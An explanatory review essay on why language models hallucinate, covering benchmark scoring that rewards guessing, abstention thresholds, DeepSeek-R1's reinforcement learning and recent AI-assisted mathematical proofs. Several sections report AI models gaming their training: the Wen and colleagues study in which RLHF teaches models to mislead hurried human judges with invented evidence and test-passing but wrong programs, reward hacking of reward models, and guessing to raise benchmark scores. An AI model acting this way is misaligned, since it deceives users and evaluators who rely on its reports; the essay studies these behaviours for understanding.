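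Some errors come from a model's limitations rather than from missing facts. Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" it needs is more than two words back. If the two are equally common, it will get at least half of the sentences wrong. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting letters is the same kind of error, since a better model, DeepSeek-R1, gets the count right by spelling the word out. Better models can remove errors like these, but not errors caused by missing facts.

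### Models that can abstain or search

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to what several researchers have concluded. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a database or with a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so makes no errors. The bound allows this because the program's output does not match the training text, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore applies to models that still imitate their training text closely, which hardly anyone uses. Chatbots in common use have had further training, which could in principle teach them to abstain whenever they lack a fact.

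Another objection is that a chatbot that can search for the obituary does not need to have read it in training, so the singleton rate matters less. Kalai and colleagues reply that search sometimes finds nothing reliable, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing in those cases. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounted letters. OpenAI adds that some questions cannot be answered, so accuracy will not reach 100% even with search and reasoning. These replies are sound, but they do not show how often a model with a good search tool has to guess.

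### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. If a model does not know the answers to 200 questions on a 1,000-question test but has a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly, guessing would add about 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones. The model's accuracy would rise by about two percentage points, and the 180 errors would not lower its score.

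To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

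Tests for hallucination already existed, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more would be enough. They contrast hallucination with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas a model that learns to abstain loses points on almost every other test its developer reports.

Developers may use benchmark scores to choose between training methods or versions of a model, and they may also train directly on the benchmark questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes such training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Any response without the right number gets zero reward, so an honest refusal is treated the same as a wrong number. Over many rounds, training favours responses that contain some number. The paper uses this to explain a result by Yin, which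 links training on GSM8K to hallucinated use of software tools. If the explanation is right, a habit of always answering can spread from mathematics, where nearly every problem has an answer, to tasks where the model should decline.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. The instructions state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

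$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The preprint prints 2, which does not follow from its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring the same model would expect 0.6 points and should guess.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering, 60% sure | Expected score for answering, 95% sure |
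|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used the same idea, taking marks off for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. Researchers had also penalised errors in tests of hallucination before 2025, but mostly without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because models can't be ranked fairly under an unstated rule. The ranking would depend on the size of the penalty, with cautious models doing better when it is heavier. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do well at every level. They also want the rule added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, since developers already care about those scores.

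According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), their 2026 paper keeps the threshold but changes the points. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns *t*, the threshold, so no score falls below zero. With a threshold of 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining, so abstaining is still the best decision.

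Some newer tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before they answer, and takes off four points for a wrong answer, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how they behave as sold. This is useful to buyers, but Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to state the penalty. Both are tests of factual reliability, and neither changes the scoring of a mainstream benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error next to accuracy, but its main score still gives no points for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination, since a model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would have a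 perfect calibration score.

### Whether models follow the rule

Stating a penalty for wrong answers does not ensure that a model will act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 models on 1,273 medical questions, with penalties stated in the instructions. No model ever abstained, whatever the penalty, and the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 25 points, even a model that got only 6% wrong would average 0.94 − 0.06 × 25 = −0.56 points per question, while abstaining on every question would have scored zero.

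Penalties had more effect on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 5% without a penalty and on 21% when a wrong answer lost 100 points. Under that penalty, answering is worthwhile only at about 99% confidence, yet GPT-4o still answered nearly four in five questions.

Moon tried to find out why models respond so weakly. He tested 12 versions of four openly published models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Given only the rule and a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. It changed the rate by less than one percentage point with the added line and lowered it slightly without the line.

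A model could fail in this way because it does not know how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires, the models scored 0.04. So these models had trouble applying the rule as well as judging their own answers. In the ordinary test, some versions declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. In the worst case, this kind of inconsistency affected 40% of the questions.

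Larger models do better, but still not well. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, and Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than a model that always abstained. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the threshold was only 10%. That is too cautious, unless its confidence was below 10% on almost half of the questions.

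These results do not refute the claim about incentives, because developers had trained the models mainly under other rules, and the proposal is meant to change what they train for. The results do make benchmark scores harder to interpret. If a benchmark adds both a penalty for wrong answers and an explicit option to abstain, models may abstain much more often, and the wording of the option may account for nearly all of the increase. Moon therefore recommends reporting whether a model's decisions change with the threshold, along with how often it abstains.

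### Whether new scores would change products

The proposal assumes that developers respond to changes in benchmarks. In support, Kalai and colleagues cite companies that publish their results on the tests the paper criticises, but they report no experiment in which changing the scoring led to a different product. New scoring would directly change training only where developers train on the benchmark. Other developers would respond for the sake of their reputation, by trying to rank well under the new rules.

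OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, while the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. This suggests that developers already have some freedom to make models abstain more, which weakens the claim that only new scoring can solve the problem. It doesn't show how much further OpenAI would have gone if the benchmarks had rewarded abstaining.

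Users may also want answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date and gets "I don't know" has learned little, and may prefer a rival chatbot that gives one. WildBench's low marks for unhelpful replies reflect the same preference. If this preference is strong, models could keep guessing even after every benchmark had changed. Kalai and colleagues recognise that the right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it would do, which varies with the user and the task. They consider it impractical to work this out for each case, and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

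### What human raters reward

Ordinary scoring explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but it does not fully explain the confident tone. A grader that looks only for the right date gives the same mark to "30 September" and to "possibly 30 September, but I'm not sure". The tone could come from imitating confident writing, or from human feedback training if the people who compare answers prefer the ones that sound sure.

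In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The first task had an answer key and the second had a full set of tests, so the researchers could check whether people judged the model's answers correctly.

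The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated human judgment fairly well, correlating with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

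Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table show how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were mistaken, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
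|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the readers did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The readers had not become careless, as they used the full three minutes in both conditions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

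Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. One reader cited an answer's made-up economic statistics as a reason to agree with it. The programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test that a student wrote. In one case, the new program passed all of the student's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58% for the old program.

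The experiment shows that training on quick human judgments can make errors more convincing. It does not show that an assured tone was responsible, because the answers also became more coherent and offered more evidence. The models were small and are now several generations old. The judges also worked under time limits, and a reader with an hour for the passage might have caught many of the errors. Wen and colleagues respond that users of sites such as Chatbot Arena often spend only about a minute on a comparison, and companies use those ratings to train and advertise their models.

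Hosking and colleagues provided more direct evidence about tone in a 2023 study, cited by Wen and colleagues. They found that people tend to approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. Language models used to grade answers can have a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that these models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Moon (2026) found that models became more overconfident after the stage of training where they learn from preferences. He tested four models before and after this stage on 500 multiple-choice questions. He measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gave to its chosen option minus the share of questions it got right, and this gap grew by about 9 percentage points. These are internal probabilities, so the wording of the answers may not have changed. The comparison also cannot show whether the gap grew because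 the preferences favoured confident answers or because of something else in that stage.

These findings are compatible with the evidence that human feedback training reduces some hallucinations, since raters can still penalise the falsehoods they recognise.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also used the same training method to reward models for being correct according to the answer key or the full set of tests, rather than for what a hurried reader believed. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

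## The view that models can learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers

Some researchers think a language model can learn to reason by trying many solutions to problems, with training that rewards the correct ones. On this view, nobody has to show the model how people think. Similarly, a student can learn algebra by attempting problems and checking the answers at the back of the book, as well as by reading worked solutions.

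The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Like Richardson and colleagues, its researchers complain that the answers people write for models to imitate often leave out reflection and checking. They trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without adding any human examples, instead of collecting fuller ones, because they suspected that such examples might hold a model back by confining it to human methods.

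### Training R1-Zero

The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the practice questions, which included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems.

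For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the key and gave 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For computer code, it ran a set of tests. The model also received a reward for using the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to check whether they are correct. It also chose not to train a reward model to assess the reasoning, since a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, a problem called reward hacking.

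The model trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average contestant's score.

The responses also became much longer. More of them contained checks and alternative approaches, although the reward depended only on the answer and the format. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one algebra problem, the model interrupted its working to remark on an "aha moment", then started again from the original equation.

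R1-Zero still learned from human reasoning, however, through its base model. That model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says exposed it to many written examples of reasoning. Some web pages in the text also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible attempts for the reward to select from. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can improve greatly without new worked examples, but it doesn't show that the model could have done so without the examples in its pretraining text.

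### Scoring attempts against one another

DeepSeek's training method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. If there are *G* attempts and attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. It also limits how far the model can change at once.

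Suppose the model makes eight attempts, all in the right format, and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, no attempt would differ from the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

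An attempt that ends with "I don't know" earns 0, so it gets −0.58, just like a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found the same fault in benchmarks. A lucky guess gets 1.73, just like a sound solution, and every token in a successful attempt shares the credit, including those in mistaken steps.

Lucky guesses are rare when the answer is a three-digit number, but the science questions had only four to eight options. Eight blind guesses at a question with four options would produce two correct answers on average, as in the example. Over thousands of questions, a sound method should still become more common because it succeeds more often than guessing, but where the model has no sound method, only guessing earns a reward.

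### Why DeepSeek added written examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of written examples of reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that an early version of DeepSeek's report gave readability and better performance as the reasons for this.

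Much of this material came from R1-Zero. The researchers kept attempts that were readable and had the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some reasoning traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The supplement describes the motive for this style as mainly commercial, because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts. The researchers also warn that the style may lead users to trust the model too much.

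DeepSeek then alternated between practice and further examples. The table gives the percentage scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After reasoning practice | After more examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
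| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

After training on the first examples, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the loss to the small number of examples. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly that making traces readable to people reduces accuracy. The finished model's GPQA score fits their claim, but its AIME score does not. DeepSeek did find that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made it slightly less accurate.

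### What intermediate steps can and cannot do

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to give 17 × 23 immediately, it must do all the work before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, it only has to add the two numbers. The text stores the partial results, and each new token allows another round of computation that builds on the last. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that reasoning models do no deeper computation per token than the models they came from; they gain from working over a longer text.

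Intermediate steps also let the model check its work, for instance by comparing 391 with the rough estimate 20 × 20. Such checking seems to help less than the traces suggest. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, reflection rarely changed the model's first answer, but training on traces that contained reflection made first answers more accurate.

But intermediate steps can't supply a missing fact such as a person's birthday, and practice doesn't solve this problem either. If a model guesses dates at random, it has only about a 4% chance of hitting the right one in 16 attempts. When a guess is right, training makes the model more likely to give that date for that person, but doesn't help it with anyone else's birthday.

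R1-Zero and the finished R1 both scored about 30% on SimpleQA. Between these versions, the score fell to 18% after training on the first written examples, then recovered to 28% after reasoning practice. The model is unlikely to have learned that many obscure facts from mathematics and programming problems. It more likely had them already, and training on the examples made them harder to recall. Reasoning may therefore help a model recall a fact, but Hu and colleagues cite work in which longer reasoning did not reliably improve factual accuracy.

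### Human-like reasoning or approximate retrieval

Researchers disagree about what models learn from this practice. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the model does something closer to remembering.

Before reasoning models appeared, Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds text word by word from patterns in its training. On this account, this process lets a model combine pieces of many documents into something new, but it also produces hallucinations, because nothing guarantees that the result is true.

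GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block-stacking problems that Kambhampati's group gave it. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, although the logic of the problems was the same and standard planning programs still solved them easily. This suggests that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. The group judged o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to be fundamentally different from earlier models but still far from robust (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024).

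Kambhampati's current hypothesis keeps the retrieval and adds outside verification. A checker identifies the successful attempts during training, and the model becomes more likely to write text that the checker would accept. The reasoning trace then works like an addition to the user's request. If *T* is the task and *PA* the added text ("prompt augmentation"), Kambhampati and colleagues express the idea as

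$$P(\text{LLM}(T + PA)\ \text{solves}\ T) > P(\text{LLM}(T)\ \text{solves}\ T)$$

The added text only has to make a correct answer more likely, and doesn't have to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog your memory. His group has found that models trained on deliberately wrong reasoning traces can still reach correct answers.

Kambhampati and colleagues also reject DeepSeek's interpretation of the "aha moment". A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. They argue that nothing comparable happens in the model, because the only difference at the next step is one more word in the text. This is a good reason not to treat the word as a report of insight. But writing "wait" could still have an effect, since a useful partial result, such as 340, also affects later steps through the text. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found internal signals of whether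 an answer was correct, and these signals were closely related to reflection.

Longer traces are not good evidence of harder thinking either. Kambhampati and colleagues say that sharing the final reward evenly among tokens, as DeepSeek did, encourages models to write longer traces even when the extra length doesn't help. They trained a model on complicated mazes and then gave it a space with no walls. The route was trivial, but the model often wrote extremely long traces and failed to find it.

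It is also unclear how much ability the practice adds. Hu and colleagues describe work by Yue and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with their base models. The reasoning models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. This suggests that training had made good solutions more likely without creating new ones. However, another study found that training led to solutions the base model had not produced. The survey describes controlled tests that may reconcile these results. In them, reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the model had already learned the basic skills and had to combine them. Combining skills is more than repeating stored solutions, though a supporter of the retrieval hypothesis could still describe it as assembling familiar pieces.

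### Mathematical results in 2026

Mathematics has since provided much harder tests. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies.

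Bubeck cites this result in support of his view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. Kambhampati admires the result but thinks people have misunderstood why such models succeed.

The mathematicians' comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) give some support to each side. Thomas Bloom points out that the proof uses existing number theory to extend Erdős's own construction. To find it, a person would have needed to know the right techniques from another field and to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed. Bloom credits the model with great patience and wide technical knowledge. Timothy Gowers first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn it had found a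 counterexample. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not claim that the model was merely lucky.

To make the question more precise, Gowers also suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up *k* bits, a solver can do without them by trying all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. A machine could therefore replace a short hint by trial and error, but not a long one. He expects any advantage human mathematicians keep to be in efficiency, rather than in an ability that models lack entirely.

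Luck became a less convincing explanation in October, when OpenAI released 372 results on open problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21% were counterexamples. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, with some success claimed on about 9%. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The success rate doesn't measure how often the model wrote a convincing but false proof for the remaining problems.

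Outside checking has been central to some later results. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month, five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. They had checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page version written in ordinary language (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

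A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written explanation is right. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean proof is probably a real solution.

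These results rule out the idea that models can only repeat solutions they have read, since nobody had published solutions to these problems. They are still consistent with Kambhampati's hypothesis, which allows models to combine familiar steps in new ways. But if retrieval can include a new proof of a famous conjecture, it is hard to know what would count against the hypothesis. Bubeck's claim is also hard to test, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the unit distance reasoning, and only ten of the 372 results came with even a summary of the model's attempts.

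The disagreement matters most where nobody can check the answer. Some of the models' reliability in mathematics should carry over to other subjects if they have learned a general way of reasoning, but there is less reason to expect this if they have mainly learned what successful proofs and programs look like.

### Subjects without an answer key

DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that their method depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, they trained R1 on human-checked examples and with preference-based reward models. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

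The R1 results show little transfer to general requests. The first round of reasoning practice raised R1's AIME score by 15 points. Its score rose by about 6 points on AlpacaEval, which covers ordinary user requests, and fell by about 4 on ArenaHard, a similar test. The large gains on both tests came in the final stage, which included the preference rewards. However, these tests measure which answers a judge prefers, so they could miss an improvement in accuracy that the judge did not detect.

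More subjects can become checkable. DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1-Zero's training, but a proof written in Lean can be scored automatically, although someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. There is no equivalent test for a historian's account of why a war began, or for most legal advice. *Understanding AI* says that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. OpenAI expects that the ability to keep a long argument coherent will also be useful in biology and medicine, but its announcement of the unit distance result includes no test of this.

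Some subjects have answers that are only partly checkable. A hospital's records may eventually show whether a diagnosis was right, so a model could practise on past cases. But a doctor can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong, or reach the right diagnosis by luck. Rewarding a model only for correct diagnoses would therefore penalise some good reasoning and reinforce some lucky guesses.

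## Does reasoning training reduce confident errors?

Reasoning training makes models much more accurate on problems they can work out. Its effect on how accurately they recall facts is smaller and less consistent, and in several experiments it made models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. Few experiments isolate the effect of this training by testing one model before and after it, with nothing else changed. Researchers more often compare two released models that also differ in size, data or other training.

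### Answers that can be worked out

DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes close to the ideal comparison because DeepSeek tested the same model throughout its reinforcement learning. By the end, the model made about a quarter as many errors on the 2024 AIME as it had at the start. If it sounded equally sure before and after training, its confident errors fell by the same proportion.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also compares s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, the model from which its developers fine-tuned it. s1.1 was more accurate on mathematics and science problems, and its accuracy rose further when the researchers let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512.

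It is harder to tell whether models sound less sure when they are still wrong. An outcome reward does not encourage this, because a hedged wrong answer scores the same as a confident one. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. Most abstentions by the models they tested were on questions that lacked a proper answer, which implies that the models seldom hedged on answerable questions, including those they got wrong. If a model gets 30 out of 100 answerable questions wrong and hedges on only five of the 100, at least 25 of its errors show no sign of doubt. This evidence is indirect, though, and comes from ordinary models as well as reasoning models.

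A wrong answer can also look well supported. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning trace in which a model gave the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. It got three more remainders wrong, used them in later multiplications and gave an answer that agreed with the faulty working. In another trace, the model correctly showed that either of two pairs of clues was enough to solve a problem, then chose an option that contradicted this.

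### Familiar associations

Some wrong answers come from following a familiar association instead of the details of the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. People usually walk such short distances, but here that would leave the car at home.

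Hu, Tong and colleagues describe this as a competition between two paths. Each path combines a "key", which is a cue in the question such as "50 metres" or "car wash", with a "task", which is what the model has learned to do with that cue. Let π be the frequency with which a path's key and task occur together in the pretraining text, and let *q* be the probability that the path leads to its own answer. With *s* for the shortcut and *c* for the correct path, they derive the approximate relation

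$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c} \times \frac{q_s}{q_c}$$

They assume the last fraction is at least 1. If the shortcut is ten times as common in the pretraining text, the model should be at least about ten times as likely to give the shortcut answer.

The derivation also assumes that the rest of the question doesn't help the model decide which of the two keys matters. That is a strong assumption, because a model that never used the decisive detail would fail whenever the shortcut was more common. Hu, Tong and colleagues accept that a model can avoid the error if it has learned from text containing both keys together.

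They built a test called TrapQA to look for such errors and ran it with web search turned off. One part has 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks a practical constraint. DeepSeek chose wrongly on 36.4% of them, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. Gemini's low rate shows that a model can usually avoid the tempting option.

The other part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the only options were the scientists' names, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. They also asked about the relevant facts separately and found that many errors remained even when the model answered those questions correctly.

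Reasoning could plausibly reduce these errors, since the model has the fact but fails to use it. But the range of error rates doesn't show how much reasoning training helps, because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. TrapQA also makes the model choose between two answers, so it can't distinguish confident errors from hesitant ones.

### False answers about people

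Public concern about the factual accuracy of reasoning models grew after OpenAI published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on the safety tests of two new reasoning models, in April 2025. Both gave more false answers about people than the older reasoning model o1. The figures come from SimpleQA and from PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people.

| Test and measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
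|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones as well as more false ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why.

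The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would give o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26. The share of answers that were wrong also rose, from about 25% to 36%, but this could have happened just because o3 attempted harder questions.

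The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning training, since all three models are reasoning models and OpenAI did not isolate what had changed between them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI did not seem to have published further details of PersonQA, and he was not sure the result deserved dozens of headlines.

Later reasoning models did not all follow this pattern. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and made far fewer errors. Both are small reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't always make a model guess. But the comparison can't show which change in training made the newer model more cautious.

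The website Aigazine reports figures from a later OpenAI system card, based on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the answers. About 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8% and then fell to 5.8%. These second-hand figures are much lower than o3's 33% hallucination rate on PersonQA, but OpenAI designed PersonQA to provoke hallucinations, and many ordinary conversations require few obscure facts.

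We can't assume these figures hold for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers generally not to compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's graders, datasets and policies change. AA-Omniscience, an independent test that penalises wrong answers, provides a more consistent measure, although it too has changed. Its best scores have risen sharply since November 2025, so recent models have a much better balance of right to wrong answers. But even the most accurate model in the test appears to give a wrong answer more often than it abstains. None of these scores separates the effect of reasoning training from the effects of greater knowledge or other changes.

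### With and without web search

With web search, a model can look up a birthday it never learned. Reasoning could help it choose what to search for and notice when two pages give different dates. Reasoning could also introduce new errors. Yu and colleagues cite research in which models fine-tuned for reasoning tried to use tools that were not available.

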